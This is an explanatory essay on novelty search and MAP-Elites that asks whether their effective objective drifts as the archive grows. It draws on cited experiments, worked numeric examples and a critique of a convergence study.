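# Does the objective of novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms shift as they run?

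## What do novelty search and MAP-Elites reward?

Novelty search is a computer method for finding solutions to a problem, such as a way for a robot to walk. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found, regardless of how well the candidate does the job. Lehman and Stanley first presented the method in 2008 and gave its standard description in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) describes MAP-Elites, which does take performance into account. It sorts solutions by type and keeps the best one of each type. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm, a search that returns many different solutions, each good of its kind.

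In both methods, the reward for a new solution depends on the solutions found before it. A robot gait that gets a top score early in a run may get almost nothing a thousand rounds later, even though neither the gait nor the scoring rule has changed. Whether the search still has the same objective depends on the details of each algorithm.

### Evolutionary search and deception

Both algorithms are forms of evolutionary search, which maintains a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate has a genome, a list of values that specifies it; for a robot, these might be the connection weights of the neural network that steers it. A fitness function tests a candidate and returns a number for how well it did. In the common version, described in *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm starts each round, or generation, by making B new solutions.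 It does this by changing a copy of an existing genome at random (mutation) or combining parts of two genomes (crossover). It then tests the new solutions, ranks them together with the old ones, and keeps the N with the highest fitness (selection). The algorithm needs only the fitness of each candidate, not a formula for the fitness function or its slope, which makes it useful for robots and physics simulators.

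Selection by fitness assumes that small changes to good solutions lead to better ones, but this assumption can fail. For example, suppose a robot must reach the exit of a maze, and its fitness is how close it is to the exit when time runs out. If a dead end stops at a wall beside the exit, robots that drive into it score well. A robot that starts along the longer, correct route scores worse and drops out of the population before its descendants can reach the exit. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive. Lehman and Stanley's everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. Pulling seems like progress, but you have to push your fingers together to free them.

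Goldberg's original 1987 definition of deception concerned small pieces of genome that mislead the search when crossover combines them. Lehman and Stanley use the word more loosely, calling a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time, which is close to calling it hard. The maze is deceptive in a narrower sense than theirs, which is the one that matters here, because following the score leads the search the wrong way.

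### The behaviour descriptor

Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of how much solutions differ. Comparing genomes would not help much, because many different networks can drive a robot into the same corner. Novelty search instead compares behaviour descriptors, which are short lists of numbers that describe what a solution does. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the descriptor, which records how a solution solves the problem, from the fitness value, which records how well. In a maze, the usual descriptor is the robot's final position, given as two numbers. For a walking robot, it is often the pattern in which the feet touch the ground.

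A person normally chooses the descriptor, and that choice determines what can count as new. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as the same.

### Novelty search, step by step

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, write the algorithm in about its simplest form:

1. Fill a population with N random genomes and start an empty archive, the stored record of earlier solutions.
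2. Make B offspring by mutating members of the population.
3. Run every solution and record its behaviour descriptor.
4. Pool the population, the offspring and the archive into a reference set, and give each solution a novelty score against it.
5. Copy some of the offspring into the archive.
6. Keep the N solutions with the highest novelty scores as the new population, discard the others, and go back to step 2.

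The novelty score is the average distance from a solution's descriptor to its k nearest neighbours in the reference set:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, u₁) + dist(x, u₂) + … + dist(x, uₖ)]

Here x is the solution, u₁ to uₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is the distance between two descriptors. A person sets k in advance, usually at 10 or 15. (The formula in the 2011 paper starts its sum at 0, so it adds k + 1 distances before dividing by k. Doncieux and colleagues start at 1, which is clearly what Lehman and Stanley meant.) Solutions in emptier regions score higher because their nearest neighbours are farther away.

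Versions differ in what the reference set includes. According to *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021), the most common choice is the archive plus the current population. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes a score that uses the archive alone. Lehman and Stanley cite a 2009 maze experiment by Mouret in which the archive and population together worked better than the archive alone. The archive covers where the search has been, and adding the population also covers where it is now.

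The rule for adding solutions to the archive also varies. Lehman and Stanley add a solution when its novelty score exceeds a threshold, ρmin, and in their basic version it stays permanently. Other researchers add the most novel offspring of each generation, or a few chosen at random. The archive can hold solutions that selection removed from the population long ago, and these still lower the novelty scores of similar solutions.

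Suppose robots move along a line and the descriptor is the point where each one stops. The archive holds stops at 0, 2 and 3, the current population has stops at 7 and 10, and k is 2. For simplicity, new robots are not compared with each other. A new robot that stops at 5 is at distances 5, 3, 2, 2 and 5 from the reference points. The two smallest are 2 and 2, so its novelty score is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. Another new robot stops at 14, at distances 14, 12, 11, 7 and 4, and scores (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. With an entry threshold of 4, only the robot at 14 enters the archive. These scores would be the same even if the robots had been built to stop at 5. If the population stays the same, a later robot that also stops at 14 scores only (0 + 4)/2 = 2, because the archive already contains that point.

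### MAP-Elites, step by step

Novelty search treats a graceful walk and a clumsy one alike as long as each is new. Lehman and Stanley soon produced a variant, novelty search with local competition, that also counts how many of its nearest neighbours a solution outperforms. Slow creatures then compete with slow creatures, and a heavy walker does not lose its place to a light hopper merely because hoppers are faster. MAP-Elites keeps the idea of local competition but replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid:

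1. Choose a fitness measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to serve as the descriptor, such as its height and weight. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, which together make a grid of cells.
2. Generate a batch of random solutions, test them, and put each one in the cell where its descriptor falls. If several land in one cell, keep the fittest.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its occupant and mutate the copy.
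4. Test the copy for fitness and descriptor, and find its cell.
5. If the cell is empty, the copy moves in. If it is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if its fitness is higher. Go back to step 3.

The occupant of a cell is its elite. There is no separate population, because the grid does that job.

MAP-Elites rewards two things, reaching a cell that no solution has reached and beating the solution already in a cell. Suppose the elite among tall, light robots runs at 3 metres per second and the elite among short, heavy ones at 1. A new tall, light robot that runs at 2.9 is discarded, while a short, heavy one that runs at 1.1 takes over its cell despite being much slower. The first robot to reach an empty cell stays there, however slowly it runs, until a faster one of the same build is found. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues express both rewards as a single fitness rule. The best solution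 in each cell keeps its fitness, every other solution gets minus infinity, and ordinary selection is then applied.

Some cells may never be filled, either because no robot can have that height and weight or because the search doesn't find one.

Mouret and Clune's first tests, in a paper they labelled a preliminary draft, suggest that the grid helps even someone who wants only the best solution. Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina, and sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, the best network from MAP-Elites beat the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They think the likely reason is deception.

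In the algorithms described so far, a person specifies the descriptor before the run. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) presents AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm that instead learns its descriptor with an encoder, a model that compresses a robot's raw sensor data into a few numbers. As it runs, AURORA retrains the encoder on the solutions it has collected.

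### The hard maze

In one of their two experiments on novelty search, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had a fixed time to get from a start to a goal, using six range sensors and a crude compass that showed the direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that begins with small networks and lets them grow, and ran it with a population of 250 and otherwise identical settings under three scoring schemes. The fitness scheme gave a robot a higher score the closer to the goal it finished. The novelty scheme used the robot's final position as the descriptor, measured distance as squared straight-line distance, and set k to 15. The third scheme assigned random scores, to check that novelty search was more than a random search. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

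The comparison used two mazes, a medium one and a hard one whose dead ends lead towards the goal. Each scheme ran 40 times on each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Scoring scheme | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average to find a solution, and fitness needed 56,334. On the hard maze, novelty search took 35,109 tests on average when it succeeded, while fitness, which rewards closeness to the goal, did no better than random scores. Novelty search also did better, by a smaller margin, in the second experiment, which used a two-legged walking robot. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and those from fitness walked 2.88.

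Novelty search succeeded partly because of its descriptor, the robot's final position. The goal is also a final position, so a search that spreads robots over all final positions must eventually put one on the goal. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness value itself as the descriptor, which lumps together all robots at the same distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The outer walls also helped, since novelty search mostly failed in a version of the maze with two of them removed. Lehman and Stanley warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is the better method in general.

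Still, the basic finding has lasted. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, used Kheperax, a current maze benchmark in which a score of 0 means that the robot has reached the goal. Over 20 runs of a million tests each, the median final score was −12.11 for a fitness-only genetic algorithm and 0 for both MAP-Elites and AURORA. In a harder maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the fitness-only algorithm got stuck near −16, as did TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, which learns from reward by trial and error. Versions of MAP-Elites and AURORA that used some reinforcement learning reached about −4, much closer but still short of the goal. In Kheperax the descriptor again made a large difference. MAP-Elites solved the maze within 200,000 tests when the descriptor was the robot's final position,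 needed about 900,000 when it came from laser readings, and made no useful progress when it came from bumper contacts.

Lehman and Stanley concluded from their results that novelty search moves towards whatever is new "with no explicit objective". In the same section, they write that it is not a random walk because it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and a quantity that a search maximises looks much like an objective. If novelty is an objective, it is an unusual one, because the same individual gets different scores in different generations, as Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx point out in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019). The rest of the text examines whether these searches have an objective and whether it stays the same while they run.

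## When the archive grows, does the objective change or only the scores?

The word "objective" can refer to the rule that produces the scores, or to the preferences that result from the rule at a given moment. In an ordinary search for the fastest robot, the rule always produces the same preferences, because a robot that is faster than its rival today was also faster yesterday. In novelty search, the same rule can produce different preferences as the archive grows, so the two meanings need separate names.

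The formal objective is the scoring rule written down before the run. For novelty search, it is the novelty score F(x, R), a function of a solution x and a reference set R.

The effective objective at generation g is the ranking of possible solutions that selection applies, given by F(x, R_g), where R_g is the reference set at that generation. Objective drift is a change in the effective objective over time while the formal objective stays the same. These are working definitions, since the field has no settled terms. In *BR-NS*, for example, Salehi and colleagues define a separate novelty objective for each generation, while others use "objective" only for the formula.

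Selection mostly uses the order of solutions, so the effective objective is their ranking rather than their scores. If every novelty score halves, the same solutions survive.

### Falling scores and reversed rankings

Take the robots on a line again, but set k to 1 and, for simplicity, let the reference set be the archive alone. One robot stops at 5 and another at −3. Their scores depend on what the archive holds:

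| Stops in the archive | Score of the robot at 5 | Score of the robot at −3 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 6 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 0, 6, −3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Adding stopping points at 1 and −1 to the archive lowers both robots' scores, but the robot at 5 still ranks above the robot at −3, so a search that can keep only one of them makes the same choice as before. Adding a stopping point at 6 instead puts the robot at 5 below the robot at −3. The ranking reverses even though the robots and the scoring formula stay the same. A further stopping point at −3.5 reverses the order again.

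No score in the table ever rises, and none can when a permanent archive is the whole reference set, because a new entry can only replace one of a solution's nearest neighbours with a nearer one. But scores drop a lot close to the new entry and not at all far from it, and this unevenness causes the reversals.

With k = 1, almost every new archive entry reverses the order of some pair of stopping points. When the search archives a robot that stopped at p, the score at p drops to 0. Points outside the archive still score above 0, so those that used to score less than p, such as points right beside an old entry, now outrank it. A growing archive can therefore preserve the order of a few robots, but hardly ever the order of all possible robots. Larger values of k reduce the effect. With k = 15, the score of a robot that stops exactly at a new entry drops by only one fifteenth of the distance to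 its former fifteenth-nearest neighbour, so its rank changes only relative to robots with similar scores.

Falling scores can matter even when the ranking stays the same, because Lehman and Stanley's rule for entering the archive uses the score itself. With an entry threshold of 2.5, both robots in the first row of the table would qualify, but only the robot at 5 would qualify in the second. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to raise the threshold by a fixed percentage when too many solutions have entered recently and lower it when none have. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) points out that this adjustment often goes unnoticed. A lower threshold produces a bigger archive with its points closer together, so smaller differences count as new.

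### Measuring the change in real runs

Salehi and colleagues recomputed the average novelty of one generation's population against the reference sets of later generations. In a deceptive maze, with an archive of up to 10,000 entries, the averages fell and stayed low over 20 runs. A second task, for a simulated four-legged robot, used a descriptor of 32 numbers that recorded the robot's path, and archives limited to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries. There the averages fell at first and then rose, in one case above their starting value. At 10 new entries per generation, the smallest archive was full after 200 generations. From then on new entries replaced old ones, so places the search had visited long before started to count as novel again.

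The four-legged robot experiment had only three runs per setting, and a population average can't show whether two particular solutions swapped places. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) provide evidence about the order in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*. They ran novelty search on a toy problem in which every solution is a point on a spiral. Mutation tends to move solutions outward in this problem, and without an archive the search got stuck near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, the search alternated between stretches of generations in which the surviving offspring mostly lay further out than their parents and stretches in which they mostly lay further in, and these swings shrank towards zero.

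Since mutation pushed outward throughout, the inward stretches must have come from the scores. The archive had filled with points from the outer turns, which made the inner points more novel. The formula never changed, but it gave higher scores to outward moves at some times and inward moves at others. A spiral has only one path between any two points, which probably makes these reversals clearer than they would be in a robot task.

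The same paper also illustrates a different kind of change, in which part of the novelty formula, the distance measure, changes while the archive stays the same. Distance between two points on the spiral can be measured in a straight line or along the curve. Neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Salehi and colleagues mark four points on the spiral. Two of them have the higher novelty scores under straight-line distance, but the other two score much higher when distance is measured along the curve.

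Changing the distance function changes the formal objective, because the function is part of the rule, so this isn't objective drift. The same is true of changing the behaviour descriptor. Doncieux and colleagues note that a solution's descriptor depends on the environment, the robot's starting state and the length of the test, all of which they hold constant. An algorithm such as AURORA is harder to classify, because its written rule calls for retraining the encoder during the run, which changes the descriptor.

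### The redescription argument

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the objective changes. The argument is that talk of a changing objective misdescribes a constant rule with changing inputs:

1. A solution's novelty score depends on two inputs, the solution and the reference set.
2. The reference set changes during a run, but the function that turns the two inputs into a score doesn't.
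3. The objective of a search is that function, not the ranking it gives for one particular reference set.
4. Therefore, the objective of novelty search stays the same throughout the run.

As the archive grows, the scores change but the objective stays the same. Similarly, a tourist told to "go where you have not been" who visits Rome in May and Lisbon in June will choose neither in July, but is still following the same instruction.

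*Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) makes much the same distinction. It notes that novelty search with local competition "does not involve an evolving objective function". In contrast, the paper's own algorithm, SAFE, evolves two populations side by side, one of candidate solutions and one of candidate objective functions for judging them (Moore and Urbanowicz, 2024).

The first two premises are true of novelty search with a fixed descriptor, but a similar pair is true of any search. Suppose a search uses unrelated scoring rules, f₁ in generation 1, f₂ in generation 2 and so on. Define G(x, t) = fₜ(x), where t is the generation number. G never changes, so by this reasoning a search that rewards robots for going north in odd generations and south in even ones has a single objective. The same reasoning applies to SAFE, which scores its objective functions by how much their genomes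 differ. That rule is fixed, so the entire algorithm would count as one constant function with both populations among its inputs.

If an argument implies that every objective is constant, we can't use it to distinguish novelty search from a search whose objective changes. We also can't use it to predict what kind of solution the search will favour at generation 500, because that depends on the archive as well as the formula.

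An experiment by Doncieux and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They ran novelty search on a maze task and a robot-arm task, saved the reference set, and replaced the population with random genomes. Half of the runs then continued with a reference set that kept changing, and half with the saved set frozen. With the changing set, the population soon recovered its ability to produce offspring with widely varied behaviour. With the frozen set it didn't, because the search kept choosing whatever was novel compared with the old set. The same formal objective therefore led to different populations, depending on whether the reference set could change.

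Researchers in the field generally don't use "objective" in the way the third premise requires. Doncieux and colleagues write of an "ever moving fitness landscape", and Gomes and colleagues contrast the "dynamic objective" of novelty search with the static one of ordinary evolution. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, writes a static fitness function as f(x) and a dynamic one as f(x, k), where k is the generation number. The second is a single function of two inputs, as in the redescription, and Richter still calls it dynamic. This usage shows that describing the score as one function is compatible with saying that the objective moves, though it doesn't settle what an objective is.

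Describing novelty search as following one fixed rule is still useful for some purposes. You can use the short rule "go where you have not been" to predict things about a whole trip that you couldn't predict from any single destination, such as that a tourist who keeps a full diary won't visit Rome twice while other cities remain. A rule that alternates between north and south supports no such forecast beyond the alternation itself. An engineer can also give the archive to a learning agent as part of its input, so that the reward becomes a fixed function of what the agent receives. The formal objective of novelty search is constant, but its effective objective changes with nearly every new archive entry, so people who disagree about whether "the objective" changes may agree on every fact about the run.

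### Ordinary fitness, crowds and populations

The definitions should give sensible answers outside novelty search. An ordinary search that ranks robots by speed has no drift, because a robot that runs at 3 metres per second beats one that runs at 2 in every generation, even if the population changes completely.

Many ordinary algorithms, however, score each solution by its rank in the current population rather than by its raw fitness, so the same robot may come first in an early generation and fiftieth in a later one. With a single fitness measure, a robot's score can fall, but faster robots still rank above slower ones. With two or more measures, the order can change too. Whitacre (2009), in *Evidence of coevolution in multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, found that rank-based fitness allows a form of coevolution when there are several objectives and the set of solutions that can be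 compared changes.

Suppose an algorithm ranks robots by how many others dominate them, where one robot dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Robot a scores 5 for speed and 1 for efficiency, and robot b scores 3 for both, so neither dominates the other. If a robot with 6 for speed and 2 for efficiency joins the population, it dominates a but not b, and a drops below b. If a robot with 4 for both joins instead, b drops below a. The measures of speed and efficiency are fixed, but the ranking depends on which other robots are in the population. By the definitions, this is objective drift, even though the algorithm doesn't reward novelty.

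Fitness sharing, an older method for keeping a population varied, also produces scores that change during a run. It divides a solution's fitness by the number of solutions in its group of similar ones. A robot with fitness 10 in a group of five gets 2, and a robot with fitness 6 in a group of two gets 3. If the first group shrinks to two, its robot gets 5 and moves ahead. But the raw fitness stays fixed, which limits how far the ranking can move. A robot with fitness close to zero never ranks high, however few robots resemble it. Lehman and Stanley similarly contrast novelty search with older diversity methods, which the fitness function still ultimately guides. In novelty search, any robot can rank first at some point in a run, even one that falls over at the start, if it falls in a new way.

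Novelty search without an archive compares solutions only with the current population. Its scores also drift, and they can rise as well as fall. With k at 1 and a population at 0 and 1, a new robot at 5 scores 4 and one at −3 scores 3. If the population moves to 6 and 7, the scores become 1 and 9. If it then moves to −4 and −5, they become 9 and 1. This version's instruction is closer to "stay away from where the others are now", and nothing stops the search from going back to places it has already visited.

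Novelty search can still work well without an archive. Gomes and colleagues tested versions of it on six mazes, with 180 runs for each version. Without an archive, and with novelty measured against the 5 nearest neighbors (k = 5), it solved the mazes about as often as the best versions with an archive. The result depended heavily on k. When the score was the average distance to the entire population of 200, it did significantly worse than every other version.

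### Coevolution and changing environments

In coevolution, a solution's score depends on other solutions that are also evolving, such as a chess program's opponents. Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search is "driven by a coevolutionary dynamic" because novelty is relative to other individuals. *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020) also describes novelty search as coevolutionary by nature.

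Richter's simplified models of coevolution show how close the resemblance is. In one of them, two populations of numbers work together, and the score of a number x from one population depends on the best number y in the other:

score = 8 + 2 × min(x, y) − max(x, y), for x and y between 0 and 8

If the best partner is y = 2, then x = 2 scores 10 and x = 6 scores 6. If the partner population improves until its best member is y = 6, then x = 2 scores 6 and x = 6 scores 14. The ranking reverses, as it did for the robots at 5 and −3, but the formula stays the same. The partner affects the scores here as the archive does in novelty search.

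Coevolution doesn't always reverse rankings. In another of Richter's models, a number's score is the share of sampled opponents that have lower fitness. Scores fall as the opponents get stronger, but if all numbers face the same opponents, a fitter number never scores below a less fit one, because it beats every opponent that the weaker one beats. Coevolution drifts when no single order of strength covers all the opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper does better than scissors against a crowd that plays rock, but worse against a crowd that plays paper.

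Unlike the opponents in most coevolution, the solutions in a novelty search archive are records of the past, so they don't adapt to newcomers. Novelty search also lacks what Richter calls objective fitness, the fixed standard that scores in coevolution only sample. In principle, you could find a player's objective fitness by combining its results in all possible interactions. But if you put every possible behaviour into novelty search's reference set, each solution would have neighbours at zero or arbitrarily small distance. All scores would then be practically zero and couldn't rank the solutions. Novelty search therefore has no hidden best solution that its scores approximate, though there may still be a fixed score for whole archives.

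A solution's score can also change because the environment changes. In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) study tasks in which the environment shifts at unknown moments during the search, as when a floor becomes slippery. The true fitness and descriptor of a stored solution then change, so the archive's record is out of date. This differs from noise, where measurements scatter around a fixed true value. It also differs from objective drift. The written formula looks the same after a shift, but the part that maps a solution to a behaviour has changed, as if someone had replaced the descriptor.

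You can tell the two apart by running an old solution again. Gallotta and colleagues detect shifts by retesting either the solutions that have been in the archive longest or those that new solutions are about to replace, and they treat any difference from the stored values as a sign that the environment has changed. In novelty search with a fixed descriptor and a stable, noise-free simulator, this test would find no difference. The robot that stopped at 5 would still stop at 5, so the search can compute its new score from the stored descriptor without running it again.

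## Is there a fixed objective behind the moving score?

Novelty scores change as the archive grows, but there could still be a fixed score for whole archives behind them. For the tourist who always goes somewhere new, the number of places visited is a fixed measure of all the travelling so far, and each trip raises it by one. An archive-level objective is a fixed measure like this that scores whole archives instead of single solutions.

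Some recent work still describes novelty search as having no fixed objective. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), for example, lists its "dynamic objective landscape" as an important difference from problems with a fixed objective function. Wiegand (2020), in *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search*, argued that it does have one. On Wiegand's account, novelty search searches among archives, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm searches among solutions. Each new entry turns one archive into another, and the entry rule favours archives that cover the space while keeping their points well apart.

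### Covers, packings and nets

Wiegand expresses these two goals in terms from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods, starting with a set A of points in some space and a distance ε.

- A is an ε-cover if every point of the space is less than ε from some point of A.
- A is an ε-packing if every two points of A are more than 2ε apart.
- A is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing.

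A good cover has a small ε, while a good packing has a large one. Suppose robots can stop anywhere on a line from 0 to 10, and the archive holds the stops 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Every point on the line is within 1 of an archived stop, and archived stops are at least 2 apart, so the archive is an ε-net for any ε between 1 and 2. An archive with only 0 and 10 is better packed, but the middle of the line is 5 from the nearest stop. An archive with every multiple of 0.1 covers the line more closely, but neighboring stops are only 0.1 apart.

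With k = 1 and an entry threshold of ε, novelty search builds a net. It admits only solutions more than ε from everything in the archive, so the archive is always an (ε/2)-packing. If the search continues until no admissible solution is left, every point lies within ε of the archive, so the archive is also a cover (apart from any points at a distance of exactly ε).

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, grew archives in this way. In the space of 65,536 binary strings of 16 digits, they randomly mutated archived strings and added each mutant that differed from every archived string in at least 4 digits. The archive ended with 478 strings, and the last few were the hardest to find. In the plane, which has no edges, the archive kept growing through 3,000 points, but more and more slowly, because a randomly chosen parent was increasingly likely to be in the interior,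 where its offspring landed close to existing points. Choosing parents only from recent entries sped up the growth but left gaps inside the archive and a ragged edge. Bowman and Grindrod describe reaching outwards and leaving no holes as two "meta-objectives" in tension.

A finite archive can't cover an unbounded space such as the plane for any ε, because some points are always more than ε away from every archived point. In such a space, the search can approach a net only within a bounded region.

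Novelty search usually averages the distances to more than one nearest neighbour (k > 1). Bowman and Grindrod point out that this can break the packing, because a solution can enter the archive even if it is closer than the threshold to an existing member. Suppose k = 3, the threshold is 0.45, and a new solution is an exact copy of one archive member, with its next two neighbours 0.7 away. Its score is (0 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.47, which is above the threshold, so the copy enters the archive.

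### Does the archive converge?

*Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2021) added a separate population to the algorithm, because the 2020 version drew parents straight from the archive, which most novelty searches don't do. Each solution was a list of five unbounded numbers, and mutation added a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. In every generation, μ parents produced λ children. A child entered the archive if its average distance to the k = 3 nearest members exceeded the threshold of 0.45, and the μ children that differed most from the other children became the next parents. Wiegand tried seven settings, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32, and a control that drew its parents from the archive. Each ran 50 times for 500 generations.

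Wiegand estimated the cover by sampling random points in a box and taking the largest distance from any of them to the archive. The packing estimate was half the largest distance between two archive members. A run counted as converged when the cover estimate fell below the packing estimate. This happened within 500 generations in all seven settings with a population. It didn't happen in the control, but when Wiegand extrapolated the control's curves, they crossed later than those of any other group. Wiegand concluded that novelty search can converge even in an unbounded space, despite its reputation as a "divergent" search, and that a population can speed this up.

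The packing estimate doesn't fit the definition. A set is an ε-packing only if every pair is more than 2ε apart, so the smallest distance limits ε, but the estimate uses half the largest. For stops at 0, 1 and 10, half the smallest distance is 0.5, while the estimate is 5. Adding a stop at 1.01 cuts half the smallest distance to 0.005 but leaves the estimate at 5. This doesn't look like a typo, because the packing curve in the paper rises over time, and the smallest distance in a permanent archive can't rise. The largest can't fall, whatever the search does. Wiegand took both estimates from the 2020 paper, so the earlier convergence result probably has the same problem.

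If packing means half the archive's width, the crossing shows only that the largest hole in the sampled region is smaller than half that width. An archive that fills the region and keeps spreading outwards would also meet this condition.

The size of the sampled region is also puzzling. Wiegand describes a box that extends 50 units in each direction along all five axes (0.1 times 500 generations), but plots both estimates on a scale that ends near 1.25. Bringing every point of that box within 1.25 of the archive would take more than 600 million archive members, and a run with 8 children per generation tests only 4,000. The region was presumably much smaller and probably close to the archive, so a low cover estimate would be weak evidence about the rest of the space.

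Another difference from ordinary novelty search is that all distances were measured between genomes rather than behaviours. Wiegand considers this unimportant because the question is whether an objective exists, not what it looks like for a given problem. That is fair for the entry rule, which works the same way in any space with distances. The difference matters more for convergence. Many genomes can produce the same behaviour, and a maze has walls, so an archive of behaviours can fill up in ways that an archive of unbounded genomes can't.

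The experiment is therefore weak evidence of convergence. The case for an archive-level objective depends more on the entry rule, and the argument from that rule is exact only at k = 1.

### Uniform sampling of the behaviour space

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx describe a different long-run state. They assert that novelty search eventually behaves like a uniform random search in the behaviour space, so that regions of equal size are equally likely to receive the next solution. An engineer can't normally directly sample behaviours uniformly, because the algorithm can only change genomes, and the relation between genomes and behaviours is complicated. Doncieux and colleagues support the claim with a model that they checked for consistency with one classic novelty search experiment.

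The claim that novelty search approaches a uniform distribution over behaviours requires a bounded behaviour space, since an infinite space has no uniform distribution. Salehi and colleagues restate the claim with this condition in *BR-NS*, and their archive does spread evenly over a walled maze.

The archive also has to be large. In the spiral experiments, Salehi and colleagues first ran novelty search without an archive, for 1,000 generations with a population of 30. It covered the whole spiral only when the search measured distance along the curve and mutation didn't favour either direction. With straight-line distance and outward-leaning mutation, archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed to correct the bias, and the search succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries. Real tasks usually have both sources of bias, since straight-line distance is the default and mutations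 rarely translate evenly into behaviour.

Uniform random sampling also covers a space less well than a net does. If ten points are dropped at random on a line of ten equal intervals, only about 6.5 intervals receive a point on average, while ten well-spaced points can fill all ten. Bowman and Grindrod object to the 2019 claim on these grounds, arguing that a method that keeps a record of where it has been should do better than uniform random search.

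Even if the claim holds in full, it describes where the search ends up. An objective should also account for the choices along the way, and novelty-based selection can make a population less diverse by a fixed measure. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, use two such measures, the largest distance between any two members and the total distance between all pairs. In their example, four solutions have these descriptors and fitness values, and the algorithm must delete one:

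| Descriptor | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 21 | 0 |

With k = 2 and equal weight on novelty and fitness, the algorithm deletes the solution at 11. The largest distance among the other three is 21, and their distances add up to 42 (the paper prints 41). If the last solution moves from 21 to 22, which makes it slightly more novel, the algorithm deletes the solution at 0 instead. The largest distance among the remaining three is then 12, and the total is 24. The same happens under two other common ways of combining novelty with fitness, including novelty search with local competition.

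The effect can occur without fitness. Suppose six solutions sit at 0, 1, 40, 60, 100 and 101, the archive is empty, k is 1 and only two solutions can survive. The solutions at 40 and 60 each have a novelty score of 20 and the others score 1, so the search keeps the two in the middle. The largest distance between solutions falls from 101 to 20, although keeping 0 and 101 would have preserved it.

### When do moving scores add up to a fixed one?

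There is an exact test for whether a moving reward comes from a fixed archive score. Write r(x, A) for the reward that solution x earns when the archive is A, and S(A) for a fixed score of archives. The reward is the marginal gain of S if, for every x and A,

r(x, A) = S(A + x) − S(A)

where A + x is the archive with x added. The rewards in a run then add up to the total rise in S. The reward for a given solution may change all the time, but every choice of the highest reward is also the choice that raises S the most.

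Now add two solutions, x and y, in either order. Both orders produce the same archive, so if S exists, both must earn the same total:

r(x, A) + r(y, A + x) = r(y, A) + r(x, A + y)

Conversely, if this equation holds for every archive and every pair, swapping two consecutive additions never changes the total reward. Such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total reward for building A from nothing doesn't depend on the order, and you can define S(A) as that total. Similarly, every path between two points on a hill has the same net change in height.

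Start from an archive that holds only the stop 0 and add stops at 3 and 4:

| Reward for a new stop | 3, then 4 | 4, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if it lands in an empty cell (width 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Distance to the nearest stop (k = 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Sum of distances to all stops | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In general, the reward for landing in an empty cell corresponds to a fixed score, the number of filled cells. Two solutions that belong in different cells each earn the reward, and if they share a cell, only the first earns it, so the total reward is the same in either order. The total score of a MAP-Elites grid, which adds up the fitness of the elites, is also a fixed archive score. Salehi and colleagues used a reward of the empty-cell kind on the spiral. They credited parents whose offspring landed in empty cells, averaged the credit over time, and used it to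 decide which archived solutions to breed from. Coverage improved greatly in all runs.

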